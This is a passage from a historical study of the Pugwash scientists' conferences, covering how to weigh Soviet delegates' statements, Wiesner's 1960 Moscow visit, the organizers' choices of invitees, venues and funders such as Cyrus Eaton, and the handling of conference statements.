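| What the listener observes | Probability if Moscow would accept controls | Probability if it would not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards (from 30%) |
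|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted plea for a ban | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 31% |
| Off-script concession, no planting | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 63% |
| Same concession, with planting | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.33 | 36% |
| No plea for a ban at all | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 18% |

The concession is worded identically in the second and third rows, so the listener can't tell from the remark which row applies. He has to estimate how often the state plants concessions. If he thinks the state is as likely as not to be planting them on this subject, he should end up at about 46%. Planting is plausible, given that the delegates to Lac Beauport were to present prepared proposals as their own.

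When a second delegate makes the same concession, the listener can multiply by 4 twice, reaching about 87%, if the two men spoke independently and neither remark was planted. But if both were following one instruction, the second remark adds nothing to the first. Members of a directed delegation often agree with each other, and a listener who counts each of them as a separate witness will become far too confident.

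The last row of the table follows from the first. A delegate who would almost always make the plea conveys little by making it and quite a lot by leaving it out.

### Which remarks carry information

A departure from the official line is informative only if the listener knows what the line is that month. According to The Harvard Crimson's 1963 article *Towards a Test Ban*, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year from 1959 to 1961 and again in January 1963. A Soviet physicist who mentioned three inspections at the Moscow conference in 1960 would therefore have been repeating his government's position, while the same remark in 1962, when the government was no longer offering them, would have been a real departure. An American who hadn't followed the official negotiations could easily have mistaken the 1960 remark for a breakthrough.

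Technical claims are useful when the listener can check them, because then it hardly matters whether the speaker is honest. A claim about what a seismograph can detect can in principle be checked, but in practice it often depends on disputed theory and incomplete data. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes a technical conference in the late 1950s at which Soviet and American scientists disagreed along national lines about what instruments could do, which theories were valid and how to interpret the data. So a physicist's professional standing, whether Soviet or American, is not enough to make his technical statements reliable. Measurements that the other side can compare with its own are much more useful than a delegate's expert opinion.

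When making a statement has a downside, the listener has to ask who bears it. A scientist who criticizes his government to a foreigner takes a personal risk, which is good evidence that he means what he says but much weaker evidence of what his government will do. Listeners easily confuse the two because a brave remark is impressive and the speaker plainly believes it.

The Soviet leadership took a political risk in offering three inspections, at least on Khrushchev's account. Wiesner retold that account in an interview, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986* (1986), held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting. Khrushchev had told an American reporter that he regretted the failure to agree on a complete test ban but had not dared go back to the Politburo for more, because his colleagues would have said that Kennedy was playing him for a fool. This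 suggests that the offer of three had already used up some of his political credit, which would make it a more credible signal than speeches about peace. The story is third-hand, though, and Khrushchev had an obvious interest in telling it.

The number of inspections was also less important than the quarrel over it implied. The American demand came down from 10 or 12 a year to 7, and the talks stalled there. Wiesner said in the same interview that most of his colleagues never expected to carry out an inspection. They wanted the right to inspect mainly so that opponents of a ban at home could not claim that the Soviets were cheating undetected. On this view, the Americans could learn more from Moscow's willingness to accept any foreign inspectors than from the difference between three inspections and seven.

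Silence is the hardest thing to interpret, because Western participants could not see the Soviet delegates' directives. They could only notice that a delegate avoided a subject or dropped a familiar argument. Avoidance is informative when the subject would normally come up. Russell could learn nothing about Soviet nuclear policy from Topchiev's evasion on Hungary, but it would have been worrying if a Soviet delegation had suddenly stopped asking for a test ban.

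### The delegate as a messenger

A directed delegate's official statements can still be useful. When the listener mainly wants to know what the leadership wants, a delegate who follows instructions closely is a better source than an independent one.

The letters of Szilard and Foster (1960) contain a good example. Topchiev, a Soviet academician, wrote to Szilard to follow up on Szilard's exchange of letters with Khrushchev. Szilard's reply concerned informal discussions between American and Soviet scientists, which he intended to let others arrange. Had Topchiev taken up the matter on his own initiative, he might only have been expressing a hope. Because his letter followed Khrushchev's, it was good evidence that the leadership would allow the discussions, but no evidence that they would lead to anything.

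The physicist Frank von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* that talks between American and Soviet scientists sometimes amounted to an informal "backchannel" between the governments for considering arms control initiatives. A backchannel requires people whose governments trust them to repeat a message accurately, even if they don't believe it themselves. But an accurate message can be worthless a year later, because leaders change their minds and do not always tell their scientists.

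### What Wiesner heard in Moscow

Wiesner's experience is the best test of these distinctions, because American senators later accused the Soviet scientists he met of lying to him.

Wiesner attended the Moscow conference in late 1960, just after Kennedy's election and shortly before becoming his science adviser. Walt Rostow, another future Kennedy adviser, was there too. Ruth Adams, in *Reflections 1957-2003*, remembers a feeling, "rightly or wrongly," that official attitudes might now change. According to Rubinson's chapter in Kraft and Sachse, when Wiesner returned he reported directly to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy for a test ban.

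On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, and in October it set off two explosions estimated at thirty and fifty megatons. Within days of the first Soviet test, Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume. Two years later, during Senate hearings on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, conservative senators said that Soviet scientists had been "lying" to Wiesner at the Moscow conference and that the Soviets had been planning tests "all the time."

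The Soviet delegates had been under orders to argue for a test ban since 1958, so a general statement to Wiesner that Moscow wanted one belongs in the first row of the table. The reference to Kennedy was perhaps slightly more informative, because a leadership that had given up on negotiating would have had less reason to let its scientists encourage the incoming administration. But welcoming a new president is easy, and Soviet scientists would probably have done so whether or not Moscow still hoped to negotiate.

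Wiesner may have heard more in private than his report suggests. In a 1987 letter that Rubinson quotes, he wrote that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been very important to him in his efforts for a test ban. But he was judging his own work a quarter of a century later, and the letter doesn't reveal what anyone told him in Moscow. On the evidence that survives, his report was a fair account of what the Soviets wanted the Americans to hear. It gave the State Department little reason to expect Moscow to accept controls, or to refrain from testing if the negotiations failed.

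The senators' charge of lying requires that the scientists said something they knew to be false. A government can sincerely want a test ban in December 1960 and resume testing in September 1961. The resumption is still some evidence against the scientists, because a leadership already set on testing in 1960 was more likely to test in 1961 than one that wanted a ban. But it falls well short of proof, since much happened in those nine months.

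Wiesner's own explanation, which he called conjecture, was that the Soviets had reason to be frightened. American weapons were so much better that a ban would have frozen the Soviet Union in an inferior position, and the Kennedy administration was adding to them. The CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a copy of the Senate debate on the treaty, gives some support for the first point. By one speaker's count, all but one of the witnesses before the committee believed that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons. If they were right, the halt kept the Soviets at a disadvantage, which made it a better sign of their interest in a ban than the brief halt of 1958 had been, but also gave them a growing reason to end it.

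Wiesner thought the Soviets had decided early in Kennedy's presidency to resume testing, because the first reports from the negotiations showed that they had lost interest. Kennedy took office on 20 January 1961, so even on this dating the decision came after the Moscow conference. Andrei Sakharov, one of the leading Soviet weapons designers, recalled that Khrushchev told a meeting of weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that testing would resume that autumn, and that he passed Khrushchev a note objecting. Khrushchev may have decided some time before he told them. But if someone in Sakharov's position learned of the decision in July, it is very unlikely that scientists at a Pugwash conference had known of it the previous December.

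The senators' best argument concerns preparation time. In 1958, Time magazine reported that the United States needed 18 months to prepare a full-scale test. If the Soviet Union needed as long, preparations for September 1961 must have begun in early 1960, well before Wiesner arrived in Moscow. But the figure was for American tests, and the Soviets may have been faster. Some preparation before July 1961 still seems likely, since the first explosion came less than eight weeks after the meeting Sakharov described.

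But preparation is poor evidence of a decision to test. A weapons establishment will want to keep designs and test sites ready whether or not its leaders hope for a ban, because negotiations can fail. The Soviets could also prepare without breaking a promise. The test moratorium was a set of separate government statements, and Moscow had made its pledge conditional on the Western powers not testing first. France, an American ally, tested its first bomb in February 1960. An American could have learned more about how firm the Soviet pledge was from its published wording than from asking a physicist.

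The charge ignores that what each scientist could have known depended on his job. Aleksandrov directed a nuclear institute and Tupolev designed bombers, so they might have known that weapons work was continuing, and denying it would have been misleading. Kapitza had left the atomic bomb project in 1945 and was much less likely to know. None of them could have known what Khrushchev would decide after Kennedy took office. To support the charge, the senators would have needed a statement by a specific scientist and evidence that he knew otherwise, and neither appears in what Rubinson quotes from the hearings.

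American officials were unsure about Soviet testing. In 1961 Kennedy asked a panel for advice on resuming American nuclear tests, and it examined how well the United States could detect foreign ones. The US State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* leaves the intelligence on Soviet testing during the moratorium to a separate supplement. Whether the Soviets had cheated was a question for instruments and intelligence agencies, and even an honest Soviet academician's assurance could not have settled it.

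Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave the senators a similar answer in 1963, saying that the treaty was "not standing upon the foundation of trust." The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States maintained that it could detect atmospheric and underwater explosions from outside the Soviet Union, so it did not need to rely on anyone's word about them.

Wiesner's contacts served him better later on. After the first negotiations under Kennedy, he travelled to find out what the Russians he knew were thinking, and he came back convinced that there would be no agreement yet. He was not certain that they would resume testing. His account deserves some caution because he gave no date for the trip and told the story 25 years later, knowing how things had turned out. If his memory was right, the Russians had given him bad news that no Soviet propagandist would have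 wanted to spread. He could hardly have recognized it if he hadn't already heard what they said when they were interested.

The Soviets had the same problem when they listened to Wiesner. The historian John Krige, one of the reviewers in Evangelista and colleagues, remarks that Wiesner needed no grooming because he could be counted on to present the views under discussion in official Washington. But those views did not always become policy. Wiesner first wanted to keep to Eisenhower's limit of 200 missiles and then settled on 400, but Kennedy approved a thousand. A Soviet scientist who heard Wiesner argue for restraint would have been listening to an honest man with access to the president, and could still have been misled about what the United States would do.

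## Choosing participants, places and funders

An organizer who expects the other side's government to direct its delegation can't choose the delegates or see their instructions, but he can decide whom to invite from his own side, where to meet and whose money to accept. Rotblat and the Continuing Committee considered these choices carefully because they expected critics to judge Pugwash by its associates. They had more trouble with their first sponsor than with any participant.

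### The invitation list

Pugwash was by invitation only, and the Continuing Committee often invited people recommended by someone already in the circle. In *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, the introduction to their volume, Kraft and Sachse (2020) write that the senior British and American members wanted Western scientists from both the left and the right. Where possible, they also wanted people with ties to the establishment, who made the group look less partisan and might give it access to government. The leaders were careful with the word "peace" because many people in the West took it for a Soviet propaganda slogan.

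These wishes did not fit together very well. *Patronage Impossible*, Carola Sachse's chapter on Pugwash and its first sponsor, quotes a May 1959 letter from Rabinowitch to Rotblat. He argued that Pugwash could ignore doubts about its respectability if it wanted to rouse the world's scientists, but needed the trust of the "establishments" if it wanted to carry messages between governments.

Rabinowitch cared more about the messages. He wanted British participants like Edward Bullard, a geophysicist who had led the British delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks, and Anthony Buzzard, a former director of naval intelligence. His American candidates were Amrom Katz, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, and Frederick Seitz, a scientific adviser to NATO. He thought the private meetings did not need people like Powell, the chemist and peace campaigner Linus Pauling, or even Harrison Brown, his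 American colleague on the Continuing Committee. His candidates would have made the meetings more useful to governments. But the Russians would have doubted a former director of naval intelligence who said he represented only himself about as much as the Americans doubted Topchiev.

For the Moscow conference, planned for April 1960, the committee wanted Americans "favourable to Pugwash ideas and well in with government as well", but such people were hard to get. Too few accepted to match the large and distinguished Soviet delegation, so the committee postponed the conference until September. The only reason Rotblat gave was that the date was inconvenient for the Americans. Over the summer, the presidential election campaign made American scientists more nervous. Several withdrew their acceptances, and Rotblat had to postpone the conference again.

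That September, Wiesner told his British and Soviet colleagues that Americans who went to Moscow "might be attacked at home". He also thought Pauling should stay away. Pauling, who was refusing to tell a Senate subcommittee who had helped him circulate a petition against nuclear tests, would have brought bad publicity. The committee could invite anyone it liked, but American politics largely determined who came.

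The preference for people who already favoured Pugwash also made it harder to get the desired range of opinion. Rubinson, in his chapter of Kraft and Sachse, describes a survey by Rabinowitch that drew replies from 66 members of the US National Academy of Sciences. Thirteen opposed the meetings because they distrusted Soviet intentions, and some respondents doubted that scientists were fit to discuss disarmament. A committee that recruits through friends will seldom invite such people. A few of them would have been useful at the meetings, because they were less likely to treat a scripted plea for a test ban as new information.

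Participants' access to governments also gave those governments a reason to care who was chosen. The British government, which had at first regarded the conferences as communist front gatherings, asked the physicist John Cockcroft of the UK Atomic Energy Authority to assemble a scientifically strong and politically reliable team for Moscow. Sachse adds that the Foreign Office later tried to influence who joined the British delegation and what its members said, so the delegation was less independent than the rules implied. She links these efforts to the two conferences held in England in 1962, but the committee notes she cites date from September 1960, which leaves the timing uncertain.

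The larger failure was that the committee's rules applied only to the Western participants, because Moscow chose the Soviet ones. The Western participants disagreed with each other, as the committee intended, but they did so in front of a Soviet delegation whose members had orders to agree with one another.

### Where to meet

Russell and Rotblat wanted to choose the place themselves, so at first they turned down two offers of money. Cyrus Eaton had offered to pay if the scientists met at his lodge in Pugwash, and the Greek shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis had offered to pay if they met in Monte Carlo. Russell and Rotblat preferred India, and went to Pugwash only after the Indian plan collapsed.

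A host government can keep people out without formally refusing anyone. In July 1958 the French scientist Michel Magat was due to speak at a radiation conference in Burlington, Vermont, and to give talks at two chemical companies, Dow and DuPont. American officials delayed his visa until it was too late for him to travel. Magat suspected that the reason was his "pacifist activities", as he called them, which he believed had kept him from getting a visa in 1952. The Burlington meeting had nothing to do with Pugwash, but he wrote to Rabinowitch asking whether it would be "proper" to hold international conferences in the United States if specialists like him could not attend. A delay is harder to protest against than a refusal because officials need not give a reason, and the organizer may not realize that a speaker can't come until just before the meeting.

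Pugwash first met in the United States in 1961, at Stowe, Vermont, and did not return until 1970. Other NATO countries were also difficult places to meet. Rubinson notes that East German scientists had trouble attending conferences there, at a time when NATO governments did not recognize East Germany.

Moving a meeting may only change who is absent. Kapitza, whom the Soviet government had kept at home in 1957, could attend in 1960 because the conference was held in the Soviet Union, but that location frightened off Americans. Neutral Austria had fewer drawbacks, and in September 1960 the committee discussed moving the conference to Vienna. But all five earlier conferences had taken place in the West, and the Soviet members had offered to host and had already made preparations.

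Eaton told the press that Moscow was chosen because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists to the United States. The American committee members replied that they had never explored an American venue. They were right about the decision, but Eaton's claim about visas was untested because nobody had applied for any.

Bernard Feld, an MIT physicist who ran the American Pugwash group for most of the 1960s, tried to plan around such obstacles. In 1966, when a colleague proposed a study group of American and Chinese scientists, Feld expected the US government to oppose it and thought this would put off American foundations. He suggested France, Denmark, Romania or Canada as hosts, which could have solved the visa problem but not the funding problem.

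### Cyrus Eaton as host

Eaton, who was born in Pugwash, had made a fortune in business, suffered disastrous losses in the Depression and rebuilt his wealth through coal, steel and a railway. In the mid-1950s he turned an old lodge in the village into Thinkers' Lodge, a retreat for intellectuals. He wrote to Russell on 13 July 1955, four days after the Manifesto appeared, and offered to pay for the conference it called for. When Russell and Rotblat finally accepted, they insisted that he keep the conference strictly separate from his other activities.

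Eaton was an excellent sponsor in practical matters. He paid for the first two conferences, in 1957 and 1958, and for the fifth, which met at Pugwash in August 1959. Austrian public funds made the third possible, but the Americans still needed money for travel. About a dozen donors gave $24,000, including $10,000 from Eaton.

Eaton also supplied office staff. His assistant Betty Royon and her secretaries typed papers that participants had often finished at the last minute, and worked nights so that everyone had a record of the previous day's discussion by morning. At Lac Beauport they handled nearly 1,000 pages. The organizers of the 1959 Baden conference did without Eaton's money and most of this help, and Rotblat thought the meeting was less effective than earlier ones, probably for lack of proper organization. The Soviet directive for Baden was a bigger obstacle than the reduced secretarial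 help, but the committee accepted Eaton's hospitality again later that summer.

Historians disagree about how much credit Cyrus Eaton deserves. Zaidi's *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961* draws on Eaton's papers and takes him more seriously than the scientists did. Eaton's retreats at Thinkers' Lodge began before the scientists' conferences and already had closed sessions, participants who spoke for themselves, and afternoons of croquet and fishing. For Eaton, the famous meeting of July 1957 was one of several he hosted that month. Zaidi argues that the conferences' leaders later wrote an official history that reduced him to a source of money and logistics.

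Zaidi credits Eaton with paying in full for the first three conferences, but the donation list for the third favours Sachse's lower figure. Zaidi still makes a good case for his main point, that Eaton had some reason to think of the conferences as partly his. The scientists had equally good reason to object, because they had called for a conference and set its agenda. Eaton wanted to bring in non-scientists and make the meetings part of his own programme, and the scientists did not let him.

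### The Lenin Peace Prize and the break

Eaton caused trouble because he loved publicity and held political views that most Americans found outrageous. By November 1957 Rabinowitch was complaining to Rotblat about Eaton's "drum beating" in the press. In May 1958 Eaton said on national television that the United States had a more extensive surveillance system than Hitler's, including the Gestapo. The House Committee on Un-American Activities announced that it would subpoena him but never did.

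That same month Khrushchev answered a letter from Eaton. Within days Eaton issued a statement in which he also discussed the Lac Beauport conference, although the Continuing Committee had decided not to publish any documents from it. In September 1958 he visited Khrushchev in Moscow, wrote a front-page article for *Pravda* and went straight on to the Austrian conference, where he insisted on giving one of the closing speeches.

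Matters got worse on 19 May 1960, when Eaton and his wife Anne landed in Paris just after Khrushchev had broken up a summit there over the U-2 flight. Khrushchev was waiting for them on the airfield. He gave Anne a bouquet and talked with the couple in front of the cameras for twenty minutes while his own plane waited to leave. The Soviet news agency had already announced that Eaton would receive the Lenin Peace Prize, and on 1 July he accepted it in Pugwash before about 5,000 people. Skobel'tsyn, who sat on the Continuing Committee, came from Moscow to speak at the ceremony. In his own speech, Eaton counted the five scientists' conferences together with his retreats as more than twenty conferences "held under the Pugwash name."

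American newspaper readers could hardly have distinguished Pugwash from its sponsor, Cyrus Eaton. Sachse thinks Khrushchev had hoped that a rich American sponsor would dispel the suspicion that Pugwash was a communist front, but in the United States Eaton strengthened it. American officials were probably less worried than the headlines suggested. They were building a secret nuclear shelter for the government under the Greenbrier, a West Virginia hotel that belonged to Eaton's railway, and they would hardly have put it there if they had thought him a Soviet agent.

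The Continuing Committee spent much of a three-day meeting in June 1960 on how to restrain Eaton without making an enemy of him. Topchiev said it was impossible not to invite him to Moscow. Powell wanted to avoid a formal break, because Eaton had influence with newspapers and officials. To protect the committee's reputation for independence, the members agreed to replace Royon as secretary of the Moscow conference with Pavlichenko, the Soviet delegation's translator.

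In mid-September a news agency quoted Eaton as saying that the next session of his "Pugwash Scientists Conference" would meet in Moscow. Brown, Rabinowitch and the geneticist Bentley Glass, the three American committee members, decided not to wait for Moscow and wrote a public letter. The full text is in *Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly* (1960), an issue of the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter. Rabinowitch also ran it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which he edited.

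The three thanked Eaton for his generosity and said that he had never tried to influence who came, what they discussed or what they concluded. They complained that he had become politically controversial and that his "exclusive support" might put the scientists in the wrong light. In future he could come as a guest but not as "a sponsor or active participant."

The organizers had an obvious interest in saying that their sponsor, Eaton, had no influence, but Zaidi's evidence supports their claim, because Eaton wanted changes and did not get them. His money gave him a great deal of control over how the meetings looked but little over the meetings themselves.

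The Americans wanted to drop the name "Pugwash", which was Eaton's birthplace, but Topchiev warned strongly against discussing this in Moscow. The scientists had excluded Eaton as a sponsor, but in 1962 the conference settled on "Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs", and people continued to call it Pugwash.

### What it cost to refuse money

In September 1962 the American group had $35,805. Its donors included the Danforth Foundation ($5,000), the Edgar Stern Fund ($3,000) and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace ($2,500). No single donor could have compromised the group, but their combined support gave it little financial security.

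| Date | The American group's finances |
|---|---|
| September 1962 | $35,805 in hand |
| June 1963 | "Practically no funds at hand", with an estimated need of $50,000 that year |
| End of 1964 | About $21,000 received and all but $500 of it spent |
| October 1965 | $12,418 left, $5,000 more expected and $26,450 in expenses to come |
| End of March 1966 | $45,000 in hand |

Most of the money went on travel. Sending people to the January 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, cost $6,300, more than any foundation named in the 1962 accounts had given. Some participants from poorer countries could attend only if someone else paid, so a shortage of funds could exclude them as effectively as a visa refusal. For the 1965 conference in Addis Ababa, Feld needed about $10,000 in travel money, much of it for African, Asian and Latin American scientists.

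Feld's group approached about thirty foundations in 1963. He listed fifteen as "flops", and seven of the nine still undecided later turned him down too. The Sloan Foundation replied that his request lacked the priority to "bump" the projects ahead of it. Two years later he reported that most of the old supporters were spending their money on civil rights. Scientists who had attended the conferences sent cheques, usually for $25 to $100.

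Rotblat's London office, which depended on contributions from the national groups, was also seriously short of money. The Americans had hoped to send it $8,000 in 1964 but managed $3,900. The Soviet Academy gave $3,000 in Western currency and a credit of 5,000 rubles, most of which, Feld noted, the office could not use. If Moscow had secretly run Pugwash, it would probably have kept the headquarters solvent.

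### Going back to Eaton

Rubinson writes that in the early 1960s the American group decided to take no more money from Eaton. But he also reports that in 1967 John Voss of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which had become the group's institutional home, asked Eaton on the group's behalf for $10,000 for that year's conference at Ronneby in Sweden.

The two statements are easier to reconcile if the decision was to refuse Eaton's sponsorship but not every donation from him. In the 1960 letter, the three Americans objected to his exclusive support and said they would welcome him in Moscow along with their "other supporters", but they did not promise to return his cheques. The September 1962 accounts include $1,200 from him, about 3 percent of the total, and his wife gave $500 in 1963. Brown worded a 1964 appeal for funds carefully, writing that the group had "ceased accepting Mr. Eaton's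 sponsorship."

But $10,000, unlike $1,200, was a large sum. It was as much as Eaton had given for the Austrian conference, and more than a third of what the American group had taken in by October 1965. Voss evidently saw the difficulty, because he first asked whether Eaton was one of the "untouchables". He would not have needed to ask if the group had had a firm rule. Most likely, the Americans had ruled out Eaton as a patron but continued to accept small gifts, then relaxed the distinction when they were short of money and the 1960 election was long past. Rubinson does not say whether Eaton paid.

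Relations with Eaton had not improved. When he wanted to attend the Indian conference, Rabinowitch expected him to be disruptive but thought his past donations entitled him to come, and suggested inviting him for the last few days. In 1966 Eaton wrote to the American group that aggressive anti-communists, some of them linked to the CIA, were gaining influence at the conferences. Feld found this absurd, but within a year the question of CIA money had become embarrassing for everyone.

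### The CIA and the Ford Foundation

In February 1967 the New York Times reported that the CIA had for years been funding student, academic, legal, labour and other private organizations in the United States and abroad. Rubinson finds that the American Pugwash leaders worried more about this than about the charge that they served Soviet propaganda. Soviet scientists already knew that some of the Americans advised their government, and wanted to meet them partly for that reason. But the leaders had good reason to worry about secret payments, which would have meant that the Americans had misled their foreign colleagues or had been misled themselves.

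Feld went through the group's donors and assured Rabinowitch that it could not have received CIA money even by accident. The foundations that the press had identified as conduits, he wrote, "were among the many which turned down our appeal for help". But he could compare his list only with the conduits that journalists had already exposed. Rabinowitch was less certain. He recalled that the group might have received $3,500 from the Kaplan Fund, a grape-juice manufacturer's foundation that had turned out to be a CIA conduit, and he hoped the gift had come before the fund began passing on the agency's money.

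The group was equally cautious about people. Alexander Rich, another scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalled that it had once turned down a would-be participant who reportedly lived entirely on CIA money. The following year Jeremy Stone, an economist active in the Federation of American Scientists, wrote to Feld to deny rumours that he worked for the agency. Feld replied that he had never questioned Stone's independence, though a real agent would also have denied the rumours.

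Open support could bring pressure too. British officials learned in February 1965 that the State Department had considered cutting off funds for Pugwash if the conferences kept issuing anti-Western statements. Feld did not object to advice from the department, but he worried about depending on its goodwill and did not want to become a front for official policy. Rabinowitch wrote that Seitz and Brown, both prominent in the National Academy of Sciences, wanted some influence over how the American participants behaved politically, but he did not expect them to have much success.

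The most direct attempt at interference on record came from the Ford Foundation, a private funder. After the Moscow conference, the Americans asked it to help pay for the 1961 meetings at Stowe. According to Rabinowitch, its representatives said that the group would first have to replace its leadership, meaning him, with more "reliable" people such as Paul Doty. The group changed nothing and Ford paid anyway. Rabinowitch told this story in a letter some six years later, and he was not a neutral witness, since he was the man Ford supposedly wanted to remove. Ford later spent its money elsewhere but became a substantial supporter in the mid-1960s, at one point giving about $20,000 a year.

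If he remembered correctly, the Ford Foundation, a respectable American funder, tried to interfere with the group's leadership, while the holder of the Lenin Peace Prize apparently never did. A funder's reputation is therefore a poor guide to what it will demand, and an organizer has to consider the two separately. Ford's demand failed partly because the foundation was willing to provide the money anyway. If it had insisted, the Americans would have had very few other sources of funding.

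### Bertrand Russell

In his letter to Feld of 3 March 1967, Rich was relieved that the group had kept clear of the CIA but worried about Russell. By then Russell was largely uninvolved in Pugwash. In 1960 he had broken with Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament to form the Committee of 100, which practised civil disobedience against nuclear weapons. He then turned to the Vietnam War, and American newspapers were giving hostile coverage to what Rich understood to be his mock trial of President Lyndon Johnson. Rich feared that this would damage Pugwash's reputation and make it harder to get letters of recommendation from influential people, including several senators.

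Russell's case was more awkward than Eaton's. He no longer took much part in the conferences, so the committee could not moderate his behaviour by changing whom it invited. Nor could it publicly disown him, as it had Eaton, without disowning the author of its founding document. Rabinowitch told Feld that Pugwash had for some time been "much too tame" for Russell. This was probably true, and it gave some reassurance to people who wanted governments to trust Pugwash, but American senators were unlikely to know it.

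## Deciding what to publish

The Continuing Committee had to be as careful with its statements as with its sponsors, because a text agreed on by scientists from both blocs was valuable to any government that could claim their support. The Soviet leadership began claiming it within a month of the first conference.

### The press campaign of 1957

The scientists who met in July 1957 were careful about what they signed. In the Pugwash Conference's *Statement of International Meeting of Scientists at Pugwash, Canada, July 1957* (1957), which carries twenty names, they said they had tried not to aggravate the differences between the two blocs. They also conceded that people with such varied politics would struggle to agree on anything controversial. They judged the radiation hazard from the tests so far to be small compared with natural hazards, though it needed close attention. They wanted an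 end to the arms race and "an adequate control system", but they did not ask anyone in the main text to stop testing.

Lüscher, in Kraft and Sachse, reports that Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko pointed out to the Central Committee that a growing number of scientists around the world wanted a test ban. He argued that these scientists carried great weight with the public and that the party should cite them in support of its demands. On 2 August the Central Committee agreed that the press would promote Pugwash, that the Soviet Union would hold a large conference on banning nuclear weapons as soon as possible, and that the Soviet participants would advertise it to their Western colleagues.

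Officials moved fast. A five-page statement by Soviet scientists called for an immediate ban on nuclear weapons. The archive copy is dated 3 August, the day after the decision, and the statement had 198 signatures by 13 August. The signatories called Pugwash a positive step and supported their government's June proposal for a halt to testing, which Lüscher describes as a moratorium without inspection. *Izvestiia*, the government newspaper, printed the statement on 13 August, and *Pravda* followed the next day.

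On 16 August *Pravda* published an article by Topchiev, and *Izvestiia* published an almost identical one by Skobel'tsyn. Topchiev wrote that scientists had a "sacred duty" to fight the nuclear arms race. A week earlier he had told the Academy Presidium that the Americans and the Soviets in Nova Scotia had disagreed fiercely about politics, but he kept this out of his public statements.

More than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow's House of Unions on 6 September. Nikolai Semenov, who had won the Nobel Prize in chemistry the year before, opened the meeting by saying Soviet scientists were happy that their government shared their view of atomic weapons and tests. He implied that the scientists had reached their view independently, although the Central Committee had ordered the meeting five weeks earlier. The resolution, which the newspapers printed the next day, combined appeals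 for peace with a reminder that the Soviet Union had just tested an intercontinental missile.

None of this required forgery, because the conference had taken place, three Soviet scientists had signed its statement, and the statement did call for an end to the arms race. But a Soviet reader who saw Pugwash praised alongside the June proposal could easily have concluded that the scientists at Pugwash supported the proposal. They had not endorsed it, and if Lüscher's description is right, it lacked the controls they had asked for. Their finding that the hazard from tests was small would also have been awkward for the campaign.

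Rabinowitch followed the Soviet coverage and summarized it optimistically in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that November, without access to the decision of 2 August. The participants might have protected themselves a little by adding that they took no position on any government's current proposal. Such a disclaimer would not have stopped *Pravda*, but Rabinowitch could have quoted it in reply.

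### The Vienna Declaration

The third conference, in September 1958, produced a much more ambitious document, the Vienna Declaration. The participants agreed on it at Kitzbühel, with one abstention, and then had it read to an audience of about 10,000 in Vienna. The text, which Russell (1959) enclosed with a circular letter the following March, gives further reason to doubt Topchiev's report that the Soviet view had prevailed.

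Some of it suited Moscow. The signatories spoke of coexistence between different social systems, a favourite Soviet theme. They denied that a nuclear war could be kept limited, and held that even "clean" bombs, which release less fallout, would kill most people in the cities they hit. They also took a graver view of testing than the first conference had, writing that it would claim a significant number of victims in present and future generations. But they took this conclusion from a United Nations committee whose scientists, drawn from many countries, had agreed on it, and they noted that some experts disputed the committee's assumption about very small doses. A Western scientist could sign all of this without conceding anything to the Soviet delegation.

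Topchiev was less likely to boast about other passages. The signatories wrote that nations that based their security on scientific secrecy sacrificed peace for temporary advantages, and that science should be free from "any dogma imposed from the outside". They thought completely reliable controls for far-reaching nuclear disarmament might be impossible, even though complete disarmament was official Soviet policy. They also warned that assertions of good will could not remove mutual fear. The Soviet signatories included Topchiev and Pavlichenko, and the American signatories included the physicists Eugene Wigner and Alvin Weinberg, as well as Seitz, whose NATO connections Rabinowitch valued.

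Each delegation could therefore claim success. Topchiev reported a Soviet victory to the Academy, but an American could have told the State Department, just as truthfully, that ten Soviet participants had signed a condemnation of secrecy and imposed dogma. A delegate's claim of victory is poor evidence about a compromise text. It would be more useful to know whether his country's newspapers printed the text in full, and an organizer can make full publication on both sides a condition of issuing a statement.

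The signatories had hoped for an early agreement to end all tests, but their signatures did not stop the Soviet government from resuming testing ten days after the Vienna meeting.

In his circular letter to thousands of scientists, Russell asked whether they approved of the Declaration and what Pugwash should do next. The options included large open meetings to influence world opinion and smaller, possibly private ones where scientists from different political backgrounds could exchange views. Recipients were to reply to Rotblat. According to Rubinson's chapter in Kraft and Sachse, only 20 percent of the scientists in Western countries responded to a survey that was probably this one.

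Rotblat then wrote to British scientists to find out why, and this time 90 percent answered, perhaps because he had enclosed a stamped envelope. About 48 percent favoured Pugwash, 27 percent were against and 25 percent indifferent. The most common excuse for not replying the first time was having mislaid the form (18 percent), but almost as many said they did not want to be involved in anything political. A declaration of principles evidently did little to rouse these scientists, and a more political one would probably have put off more of them.

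### The dispute over Karlovy Vary

In *Confronting the German Problem*, Kraft (2020) finds that Pugwash statements became sharply critical of the Western alliance at Dubrovnik in 1963 and at Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, in 1964. She links the change to growing European influence in Pugwash. The main target at Karlovy Vary was the multilateral force, an American plan for sharing nuclear weapons with allies. That summer, the Federation of American Scientists described the proposed force as a fleet of surface ships with mixed NATO crews and thermonuclear missiles, which would give the European members a voice in how NATO used the missiles.

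The Continuing Committee mentioned in its press release that one working group unanimously opposed the plan. Feld sent the conference papers and statements to the State Department, as he usually did. On 1 December Llewellyn Thompson, the department's ambassador at large for Soviet affairs, replied that the conference had been "a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". He thought the statement served Soviet propaganda, and he was now extremely doubtful about the whole exercise. Herbert Scoville of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which might have been expected to sympathize, agreed that such statements made the conferences less useful.

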